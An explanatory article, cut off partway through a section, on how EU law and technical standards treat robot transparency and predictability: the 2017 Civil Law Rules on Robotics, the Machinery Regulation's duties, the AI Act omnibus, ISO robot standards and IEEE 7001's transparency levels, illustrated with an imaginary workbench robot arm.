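# Requiring transparent and predictable robots, and analysing how predictable people and robots are together

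## What the requirement says and what its terms mean

Lawmakers and engineers ask for robots that work near people to be transparent and predictable. A robot is transparent to the extent that a given person can find out what it is doing, why, and how it decides. It is predictable to the extent that a given observer can say in advance what it will do. On 16 February 2017, members of the European Parliament asked robot designers for both, and to analyse how predictable a robot and the people around it are together. The request is in an annex to the Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which covers topics from drones to care homes. In the resolution, members mainly asked for a law on who pays when a robot causes damage.

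### The clauses for designers

The annex contains a Charter on Robotics, which consists of two codes of conduct and two "licences", one for designers and one for users. The Licence for Designers is a list of sentences that begin "You should". The annex provides for no authority to grant the licence, no test to pass and no penalty for ignoring it.

In one of these sentences, Parliament called for "maximal transparency" in how designers program robots, and for robots that behave predictably. In the next, it told them to analyse the predictability of a "human-robot system", considering "uncertainty in interpretation and action" and possible failures by the robot or the human.

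The first sentence ties transparency to programming and predictability to behaviour. An engineer can inspect a program without running the robot, but can observe its behaviour only when it runs in a particular place, among particular people and things. "Maximal" is also hard to apply, because Parliament specified neither a measure nor an audience. The full source code might give a software engineer maximal transparency but be useless to a nurse.

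The second sentence extends the requirement to the human-robot system, meaning the robot, the people near it, their task and their surroundings, analysed together. Parliament did not specify whose interpretation it meant. A person can misread the robot, and the robot's software can misclassify what the person is doing, so a careful designer has to account for both.

Two neighbouring clauses concern explanation. Designers should make the robot's decision-making steps "amenable to reconstruction and traceability", and they should develop tracing tools at the design stage. Those tools should help to explain the robot's behaviour, "even if limited", at levels suited to experts, operators and users. This is the most workable wording in the requirement, since Parliament accepted that an explanation may be partial and that different people need different explanations.

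Parliament asked for more elsewhere in the resolution. According to paragraph 12, it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life, and to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the decisions. Under the annex, accident investigators should also have access to source code, input data and construction details when they need them.

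Parliament asked designers for predictability in the annex, but assumed in the preamble that some robots would not be fully predictable. In its case for new liability rules, it argued that robots with adaptive and learning abilities bring "a certain degree of unpredictability in their behaviour". It had in mind robots that run on a learned policy, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that engineers train from data instead of writing out as explicit rules. The EU's later Machinery Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for behaviour or logic that develops through machine learning, though lawyers dispute how much the term covers. Parliament's two positions are consistent only if predictability is a matter of degree, in which case somebody has to decide how much is enough.

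### What force the clauses had

They were not legally binding. Article 225 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) allows Parliament to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation. If the Commission does not make a proposal, it only has to tell Parliament why.

Even if the Commission had done what Parliament asked, it would not have had to turn the clauses into law. Parliament asked it only to "take into account" the Charter's principles when it drafted legislation on robotics. The code of conduct for engineers is voluntary, according to its preamble. The Licence for Designers does not use the word "voluntary", but in *Regulating Robotics in Europe*, the legal scholar Palmerini (2017) treats both the codes and the licences as soft law, with a "complementary function" beside the directive that Parliament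 really wanted.

The Commission first responded in the debate on the day before the vote. According to Kalogeraki's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, told members that EU law on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was looking at whether its liability rules needed adjusting. In her account, he did not address the Licence for Designers. The legislative tracker Parltrack lists a formal written response under the reference SP(2017)310. On 16 May 2017 the Commission also published a paper of initiatives in response to the resolution. According to the National Law Review, the initiatives concerned product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

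The Commission often answers such requests late or not at all. Ridley (2021), in *The European Parliament as legislator*, cites a study of Parliament's requests for legislation between January 2017 and May 2019, in which the Commission replied to 66% of them and met its three-month deadline for 11%. The ethical part of this request was at a further disadvantage because the press had focused on another idea in the committee's draft, legal "personhood" for robots. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), a roboticist called that focus a great shame and considered the code of ethical conduct the most important recommendation in the document. Manufacturers' binding duties come from other instruments, mainly the EU's laws on machinery and on AI.

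### Where predictability and directability come from

In paragraph 50, under the heading "Liability", Parliament gave a reason for caring about predictability. It noted that joint human-robot activity needs common ground and should be based on "two core interdependent relationships, namely predictability and directability". These relationships determine what information the human and the robot have to share. Directability is how readily one partner can change what the other is doing. Gross, in *Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, uses "common ground" to mean a mutual understanding of the actors' behaviour and their environment.

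The paragraph has no footnote, but its vocabulary matches research on teamwork that was by then well over a decade old. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's 1996 account of joint activity to team coordination. They argued that joint activity depends on "interpredictability", meaning that the participants can anticipate one another's attitudes and actions. The worker and the robot must therefore each be able to predict the other. A worker who can predict the robot perfectly will still have trouble working with it if its software has no usable estimate of what the worker will do.

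Klein, Woods and colleagues write in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that the agreement to work together is mostly tacit, and that partners rely on subtle signals to show that they are still taking part. People give these signals without thinking, for example with a glance or a half-raised hand. A robot has only the signals its designer built in and whatever people read into its movements.

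Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had earlier paired directability with observability in *How to make automated systems team players*. They wrote that users need to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect them fluently on recognising a need to intervene. Parliament's "predictability" is roughly the part of observability that concerns what the agents will do next. The word "interdependent" probably comes from *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, in which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put interdependence at the centre of a method they call coactive design. In this method, the designer first works out what the person and the machine need from each other, then decides how much the machine should do alone.

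The two relationships depend on each other in practice. Someone who can easily redirect a robot can manage with poorer predictions of it, because a wrong guess is easy to correct. But that person also has to notice a problem early enough to act, and a stop button does little for someone who first notices the arm when it touches their hand. The Licence for Designers includes "kill switches", and the engineers' code covers making actions reversible. The clause on the human-robot system covers only predictability, so a designer who follows it literally could leave out the worker's power to intervene. That would be a mistake, because the consequences of misreading the robot depend on whether the worker can stop the arm in time.

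### Four words that come apart

Traceability and legibility are narrower terms than transparency and predictability. Traceability means that people can reconstruct a robot's decision afterwards from records. Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can infer the robot's goal from its motion so far. In some ordinary machines, more of one of these four qualities does not bring more of the others.

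Whether a robot counts as predictable depends on what the observer is trying to predict and how far ahead. For example, a cleaning robot might have a one-page program that makes it drive straight until it touches something, then turn by a random angle and drive on. Anyone can read the code, understand it completely and predict that the robot will turn when it meets the sofa, but nobody can predict where in the room it will be in ten minutes.

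A robot can be predictable without being transparent. Suppose an old welding arm in a sealed cabinet has run the same cycle for eleven years, and its maker has gone out of business without leaving the source code. The operator has no idea how the arm works but can predict its next position to the centimetre. That is good enough on most days, but the operator knows only its past cycles. If a part arrives upside down for the first time, the operator has no basis for predicting what the arm will do, whereas someone who could read the program might work it out.

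A hospital delivery robot might be strictly deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same movement. It might always back up two metres before entering a lift. The porters know this and step aside, but the same movement startles a visitor standing behind the robot.

Traceability differs from the other terms in its timing. A recorder that stores every sensor reading and command may let an investigator reconstruct an accident in full, and still give the person beside the robot no information when it would help. Legibility differs from predictability in the direction of the inference. Predictability is about inferring the movement from a known goal, while legibility is about inferring the goal from the movement. Suppose an arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. An observer who already knows which cup it is reaching for expects a straight path. That path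 is a poor clue for an observer who doesn't know, because it looks much the same for either cup until late in the movement. An arm that swings wide to the left at the start follows a less expected path, but shows sooner that it is reaching for the left cup.

The delivery robot helps explain the Parliament's phrase about the predictability of robotic behaviour. Determinism and reliability, the regularity with which a robot does what its designers intended, are properties of the robot alone. Predictability depends on both the robot and an observer, so it can change when only the observer does. After a week on the ward, the visitor knows to step aside, although the robot's software hasn't changed. A sign on the lift door would have the same effect. A software update that makes the robot's route more efficient can make it less predictable to every porter in the building. A claim that a robot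 "is predictable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observer, what that person knows and can see, and what they have to foresee.

### The workbench

An imaginary workbench illustrates these ideas, and any numbers given for it are also invented. A worker stands at the bench assembling pumps. On the far side, a robot arm takes parts from a tray one at a time and either hands each part to the worker or puts it in a bin beside the worker. The controller uses a camera image to select the action, choosing the hand-over if the worker's hands appear free and the bin otherwise. Before the arm moves, a signal light on its wrist turns blue for a hand-over or white for the bin.

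The worker then predicts what is coming from the light, the first stretch of the arm's motion and habit, and either reaches for the part or keeps their hands back. Dagioglou and Karkaletsis would count this as close human-robot collaboration because the two work within about half a metre of each other, towards a mutual goal, on tasks that depend on each other.

| | The worker reaches | The worker keeps their hands back |
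|---|---|---|
| **The arm hands over the part** | The worker takes the part | The arm waits, holding the part |
| **The arm goes to the bin** | A hand may be in the path of the moving arm | The part lands in the bin |

Interpretation uncertainty is doubt about how one side interprets the other's actions, and it has two sources at this bench. The worker may be unsure whether the arm is heading for their hand or for the bin, which lies in nearly the same direction. The camera software may be unable to distinguish a hand reaching forward for the part from one reaching for a screwdriver.

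Suppose the arm always follows its rule, shows the right colour and places every part correctly. After a long run of hand-overs, the worker sees it start to move and reaches out without checking the light, which this time is white. Engineers would call this a human error, a neutral term that covers misreadings, slips, omissions and mistimed actions and implies no blame. Neither a test of the arm alone nor its data sheet would reveal the problem, because the outcome depends on whether the worker checks the light.

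It can get worse if the controller is allowed to change its selection mid-movement. The outstretched hand looks free, so the arm swings from the bin towards the worker. Meanwhile, the worker has noticed the white light and pulls back, and the arm turns to the bin again. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping the same way have this problem, though each is following a simple rule. Engineers can use a technique called model checking, in which they write the worker's and the controller's rules into a formal model and compute whether, or with what probability, the hand and the arm end up in the same place.

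An unreliable arm can still belong to a fairly predictable system. Suppose an arm often loses its grip, but each time it stops where it is and flashes red. This is an announced failure, one that the robot detects and shows. The stop is its fallback, a simple behaviour that the designers fixed in advance for when normal operation cannot be trusted. Frequent stops may disrupt the plant's work, but the worker beside the arm knows what will happen next. If the light instead sticks on blue while the arm carries on to the bin, this is a silent failure, since the robot continues as if nothing had happened. Even if this happens only once a year, a worker who has learned to rely on the light is the one most likely to reach in.

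## Which laws already require transparent and predictable robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets binding rules that cover part of what the European Parliament had asked of robot designers in 2017. Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it in 2023. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation covers machines from chainsaws to robot arms. Many of its safety requirements, listed in Annex III, concern familiar matters such as lighting, seats and stop buttons, but a few concern what a machine communicates, how far its behaviour may change and what it records.

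### Who has to do what

The manufacturer has almost all of these duties. Before it sells a machine in the EU or puts one into service, it has to assess the risks, design the machine to meet Annex III and compile technical documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but the regulation gives no such right to the worker beside the machine.

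A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as its manufacturer. The arm at the workbench may be only "partly completed machinery" when delivered, because it can't do a particular job without a gripper, a camera and a task. If the plant's own engineers turn it into a pump-assembly station, the plant becomes the station's manufacturer, with the legal duties that brings.

Lawmakers define source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". This definition suits a hand-written program, but a learned policy consists mostly of numbers set during training. An inspector who receives the code that loads and runs the policy will learn little about how a robot arm behaves, and test results would be better evidence.

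Two general principles limit the duties. A safety requirement generally applies only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the manufacturer must come as close as it can. Requiring this is more realistic than requiring "maximal transparency", though there is still much to dispute about what the state of the art allows.

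Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay there. The UK government has announced that it will implement the regulation in Northern Ireland by October 2026, according to *UK machinery legislation*, a page by the law firm Gowling WLG.

### Communicating planned actions

Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III comes closest to a legal duty of transparency towards the person beside the robot. "Where relevant", manufacturers must adapt a machine so that it responds appropriately to people and gives operators comprehensible information about the actions it is planning, for example "what it is going to do and why".

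The duty covers only machines that have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. It is one of seven ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when they reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it does not create a separate right to an explanation.

The definition of "operator" covers people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so the worker at the bench very probably qualifies. A colleague who leans across to borrow a screwdriver is only an "exposed person", the term for anyone in the danger zone. The manufacturer has to protect that colleague, but section 1.1.6(g) does not require it to tell them what the arm is about to do.

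The regulation contains no test of what is comprehensible. A manufacturer could document which signal precedes each action and by how long, and show that typical workers can tell from the signal what the arm will do. A line in the manual explaining that blue means a hand-over would be weak evidence, since a worker can know this and still not look at the light.

The workbench light also covers only the "what", not the "why". A small display might add the reason by showing "hands busy" whenever the arm is going to the bin, so the worker would notice when the camera software is wrong. Section 1.1.2 also requires manufacturers to allow for protective equipment, so a spoken announcement is a poor choice for someone wearing ear defenders.

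Machines without self-evolving behaviour must still meet some signalling requirements. Section 1.2.2 requires every machine to have the indicators needed for safe operation. A machine must also give a warning signal before it starts, unless the operator can check that the danger zone is empty or the controls prevent a start while someone is inside.

### Foreseeable errors, limits and change

Under section 1.2.1, on control systems, "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". This requirement applies to every machine, whether or not it learns. It is the nearest binding equivalent to Parliament's clause on the human-robot system, because a manufacturer must predict what people will do in order to comply.

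The worker who reaches out after a long run of hand-overs, without checking that the light is white, is making an error of this kind. Section 1.1.2 requires manufacturers to first design hazards out or minimise them, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks, so printing "Always check the light" in the manual isn't enough. The manufacturer might instead move the bin to the other side of the bench so that the two paths diverge early, or make the arm stop when a hand enters its path. Good evidence would be a list of likely errors, based on watching people do the job, with the design response to each one and a test of that response.

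Taken literally, the rule is very strict. The regulation doesn't define "hazardous situation", and a hand in front of a moving arm is arguably in one even if the arm stops in time. Manufacturers will probably rely on the state-of-the-art principle and argue about how much risk remains.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, section 1.2.1 adds that the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer owes this duty to everyone near the machine. To show compliance, the manufacturer would have to write down the permitted tasks and region, identify what enforces these limits, and test what happens when the learned policy commands a movement outside them.

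Such a limit lets the worker predict where the arm can be, but not what it will do there. The worker's hands and the bin are both inside the permitted space, so the arm can keep switching between them mid-movement without breaking the rule.

It must also be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays safe. This restores a little of the directability that Parliament praised in 2017 but left out of its clause on the human-robot system. Lawmakers did not specify who must be able to make the correction, or how fast, so a machine that only a technician can correct might meet the requirement without helping a worker in immediate danger. The ordinary rules on stopping matter more for that worker. A machine must have a stop control that takes priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command.

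Under the general principles at the start of Annex III, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that might arise from an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The signed version of the law, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), opens with explanatory statements called recitals. According to recital 32, the assessment should also cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees.

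If the arm adjusts its hand-over speed to each worker, the manufacturer would have to assess the fastest speed it could ever reach, not just its speed on delivery day. A stated range for everything that can change, tested at both ends, would be reasonable evidence. Unintended drift comes under a different rule in section 1.2.1, which forbids uncontrolled changes in a machine's parameters that could lead to hazardous situations.

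### Records for the authorities

The regulation requires every machine's control system to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. Section 1.1.9 also requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software, legitimate or not, and to be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.

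Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems and retain it for one year. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, interprets this in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* as storing data each time such software makes a decision. Lawmakers did not specify which data, so it is unclear whether the time and result are enough or whether the manufacturer must also store camera images. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer or the plant should hold the data, since the law only requires the machine to be designed to record and retain it. A manufacturer could demonstrate compliance by triggering a decision in a test and retrieving the complete record of it.

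Both sets of records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses give no access to injured workers, insurers or safety representatives. This is far less than the "black box" for every transaction that Parliament wanted. The two sets are also kept for different periods. If an inspector takes up a case fourteen months after an accident, the five-year log may still show which software version was running, but the data on the decision itself may be gone.

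The one-year rule covers only safety functions, meaning functions that serve a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. At the workbench, the camera performs a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to keep the arm away from busy hands. If a separate device protects the worker and the camera only selects the arm's destination, the selection is a production matter and the manufacturer does not have to record it. If the worker then misread the arm's movement and an accident followed, there might be no record of why the arm was heading for the bin.

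### Is a network that no longer learns "self-evolving"?

Several of these duties depend on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation doesn't define. It is unclear whether the term covers frozen networks, which engineers train in advance and which don't learn while the machine is in use. According to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen.

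Intertek reads the term broadly enough to include frozen networks, arguing that the risk comes from the way training produces behaviour, whenever the training happened. It cites "expert interpretations" without naming an expert, and it sells assessments that the broad reading would make compulsory. But the argument has some support in recital 54, where lawmakers explain that self-evolving safety systems need outside assessment because of their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network can be just as opaque as one that is still learning.

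The wording supports the narrow reading of "self-evolving", on which a system must be able to change in use. Annex I, which lists the products that need special assessment, covers systems with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats self-evolving behaviour and the use of machine learning as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would be redundant.

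Recital 55 also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network seems to fit this exclusion because it can't learn once installed, although "programmed only" is an odd description of a trained network. References elsewhere to a machine's "learning phase" also support the narrow reading. That reading seems better supported by the text, but relying on it to launch a product would be risky.

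Official guidance has not settled the matter. A Commission expert group is writing a guide to the regulation, but in April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a safety software company, reports that the first chapters were approved on 5 November, including one on protecting software against corruption, but that the editors had still not agreed on the AI chapter. The guide will not be binding, as officials confirmed in the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), so the final decision rests with the courts.

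On the broad reading, the manufacturer of an arm with a frozen network has to communicate planned actions, enforce the limits on task and movement, and record safety decisions. If the network performs a safety function, the manufacturer also needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the assessors agreed that when a machine has such a system built in, they examine only that system, not the complete machine. In the workbench example, they would check how reliably the camera software detects a hand, but only the manufacturer would judge whether the worker is likely to put a hand there at the wrong moment.

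On the narrow reading, those duties do not apply to a frozen network, but the rules on human error, stopping and the five-year log still do. The manufacturer might still need a notified body. Protective devices that detect people are listed in another part of Annex I, where manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet.

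Under the narrow reading, only workers beside a machine that is still learning would benefit from the duty to communicate planned actions. This is awkward for predictability, because a worker can't see whether the network behind an arm is frozen, and may find a frozen one just as hard to anticipate. A careful designer can provide the signals and the records either way, and the only legal question left is then who does the assessment.

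### The move out of the AI Act

AI in machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists other product laws. The high-risk rules apply directly to products under a law in Section A. For products under a law in Section B, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply, and the rest have to come through the product law.

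The Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, along with its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Recital 37 lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and a lack of transparency among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

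The EU's 29 May 2026 consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation does not include these changes. For example, its Article 8 still lacks the paragraph requiring the Commission to adopt the delegated acts. Anyone using that version has to read it together with the July regulation.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons. They wanted to avoid applying both laws to the same machine, and they thought the specific nature of machinery justified its own rules. In the interim, they allowed manufacturers to rely on standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that complies with those standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation.

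Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the safeguards are now unsettled for two years and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry them over. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver has no record that would help work out what failed, such as a sensor or the system's training. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

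Ståhl and Romani's complaint about the delay is weaker than it sounds, because the high-risk rules for AI in products had not started to apply. They were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them for all such products to 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the delegated acts. If the Commission meets that deadline, the rules will apply to machinery no later than to other products. Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but this overlooks the one-year record of safety decisions. That record might well exist for the forklift, if its braking system counts as self-evolving, but the driver's safety representative would have no right to see it.

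Their argument about standards is stronger. Until the delegated acts apply, a manufacturer that follows an AI Act standard is presumed to meet requirements that Annex III mostly does not yet contain. The Omnibus also has no fallback rules for machinery if the Commission misses its deadline.

The new 2028 requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and one condition for that classification is that the product needs third-party assessment. If the narrow reading in the dispute about frozen networks is right, a frozen network that needs no such assessment might also be exempt from the 2028 requirements.

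### Standards for robot arms and humanoids

Annex III sets objectives, and engineers mostly find the details in standards, which are voluntary. But if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. In April 2026 the Commission told its expert group that a review of about 670 older standards was nearly complete. It plans to attach restrictions to any that fall short of new requirements, such as those on AI.

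The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that build robots into workplaces such as the workbench. The new edition includes earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space. Designers have to prevent unexpected start-up and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment. They can make the arm slow down and stop as a person approaches, or limit the force and pressure of any contact. These measures make a wrong prediction by the worker less dangerous, but they don't help the worker predict whether the arm is going to the bin.

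The general standard on machine risk assessment, ISO 12100, is also under revision. At the same April meeting, France presented a paper on a conflict between the draft and the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where physical guards are not practical, but one of the regulation's requirements mandates physical barriers. This is a problem for arms like the one at the workbench, because a fence between the arm and the worker would make a hand-over impossible.

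An ordinary robot arm usually becomes safe when it stops, but a two-legged humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Under section 1.2.1 of the regulation, moving parts must not fall, so cutting the power may not be an acceptable way to make a humanoid safe. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

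### The workbench arm's duties

Suppose a manufacturer sells the complete workbench station after 20 January 2027, and the station's camera software, a frozen neural network, also stops the arm when a hand is in the way. The manufacturer would have the duties below, though some apply only if the network counts as self-evolving.

| Duty | Owed to | Only if self-evolving? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
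| Communicate planned actions (1.1.6(g)) | Operators | Yes | Tests in which workers predict the action from the light |
| Prevent foreseeable errors from creating hazardous situations (1.2.1) | Anyone at risk | No | List of likely errors, with a tested response to each |
| Keep to the defined task and movement space (1.2.1) | Anyone at risk | Yes | Written limits and attempts to exceed them |
| Assess intended changes in behaviour (general principles) | Anyone at risk | Yes | Stated range of change, tested at both ends |
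| Keep data on safety decisions for one year (1.2.1) | National authority | Yes | Complete record of a staged decision |
| Log interventions and safety software versions for five years (1.2.1) | National authority | No | Dated log that matches the installed software |
| Meet the new requirements for high-risk AI, by 2 August 2028 | Depends on the delegated acts | Possibly | Depends on the delegated acts |

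## Deciding how much transparency a robot owes to whom

Under the Machinery Regulation, the worker beside a self-evolving robot arm gets a signal, and a national authority can get the records. Neither gets the "maximal transparency" of Parliament's 2017 resolution. Parliament did not define the term, so an engineer who wanted to provide it would first have to decide what it means.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) criticised the resolution in the year it passed, writing in *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* that it "struggles to define precise accountability mechanisms". Members of Parliament called for tools to explain the rationale and logic of a robot's behaviour but did not define them. A parliamentary committee had named two safeguards from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: a right to obtain an explanation and a duty to inform people. Parliament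 still called for compliance with the GDPR in the final resolution but no longer mentioned either safeguard.

The GDPR alone does little for someone at a workbench. Wachter and colleagues point out that its safeguards on automated decisions apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or significant effects, so a company that keeps a human involved for safety may take its robot outside those safeguards. The workbench arm's decisions probably don't have such effects anyway, since it only decides where a pump part goes. Wachter and colleagues wanted more work on methods that don't require anyone to understand a system fully, such as certification before use and audits of its inputs and outputs.

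### Five audiences, each with its own scale

Thirteen days before Parliament voted, the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed a way to make transparency testable. He wrote in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that "transparency is not one thing", because an elderly person does not need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it does. The proposal became IEEE 7001, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers offers free of charge (IEEE, 2021).

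*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular stakeholder. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to that person, so giving a nurse the source code does not count as transparency.

The standard covers five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale of transparency from 0 to 5. Each level describes a property, such as a data log, and the assessor checks whether the robot can be shown to have it. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed robot already offers or could easily offer. Some of the higher levels depended on research that was still under way in 2021.

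Winfield and colleagues set out two of the scales level by level, in a shortened version for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that can play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
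| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualising the log |

Unlike the levels for investigators, those for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer users the simulation without the manual. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, so the published standard presumably fills the gap at level 5 for users.

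Winfield and colleagues give less detail on the other scales. For the public, a level 1 robot is recognisable as a machine and identifies itself as one. At level 2, people can also see where its sensors are and find out what data it stores and why.

Certifiers first get documents showing how the maker tested the robot, and at level 3 they get a high-level model or simulation of it. Higher levels may add the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for a learning system, details of the training data. Lawyers get evidence about the company: certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, ethical governance processes at level 3, and complete audit trails at level 4.

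A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot arm with a decent manual and no other transparency measures would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. They want makers to report the level reached for each group, and a buyer should ask for all five levels.

The users' scale also has no level that requires the robot to signal what it is about to do, which matters at the workbench. The manual helps before work starts, the "why" function explains an action already taken, and the "what if" function deals with hypothetical cases. The light on the arm's wrist is the worker's best clue in the second before the arm moves, but it would not qualify the arm for any level on this scale.

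The five groups also leave out system integrators, such as the engineers who fit a bought arm with a gripper and a camera. IEEE 7001 treats builders as people who apply the standard, although these engineers depend on what the arm's maker tells them. A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), includes system integrators among the groups for which it sets explainability objectives.

### Assessing a toy bear and specifying a vacuum cleaner

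The standard has two uses. In a System Transparency Assessment, an assessor scores an existing robot. In a System Transparency Specification, a designer decides which levels a new robot has to reach, and why.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear. It has a chatbot that runs over the internet, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might trip over the bear, become addicted to it or believe that it cares for them. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the makers have since added a recorder.

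| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces itself as a robot when it is switched on or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | Certification under an electric toy standard, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
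| Lawyers | 2 | The ethical risk assessment |

The scores are useful mainly for showing what the next level up would add. If the bear crawled towards a staircase, investigators with a level 2 log could see what its cameras recorded and which motors ran, but the log would not have to include the decision to go that way. At level 1 for the public, a visiting child need not be told that the bear's eyes are cameras. One weakness of the assessment is that the parents' manual earns its level whether or not any parent can follow it. The definition of transparency requires information to be in a meaningful form, but the test at each level mostly checks whether a feature exists.

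To illustrate the specification, Winfield and colleagues imagine nextVac, a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company visits the sites, writes the transparency specification, then drafts the product design. It puts the design through an ethical risk assessment and repeats the process until the design is acceptable. It settles on transparency levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers.

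The company also has to explain which levels of transparency it leaves out and why. The cleaner has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate, so users don't get a "why" function. Investigators don't get the reasons for its decisions because it has few behaviours and does not learn. An assessor can challenge these justifications, and they stop applying if a later model does learn.

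### Three readings of "maximal"

Read literally, "maximal transparency" means that the designer discloses everything to everyone, including source code, network weights, logs and test results. This is nearly useless to the worker, and it might not even satisfy an expert. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a neural network is transparent if someone can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves as a whole.

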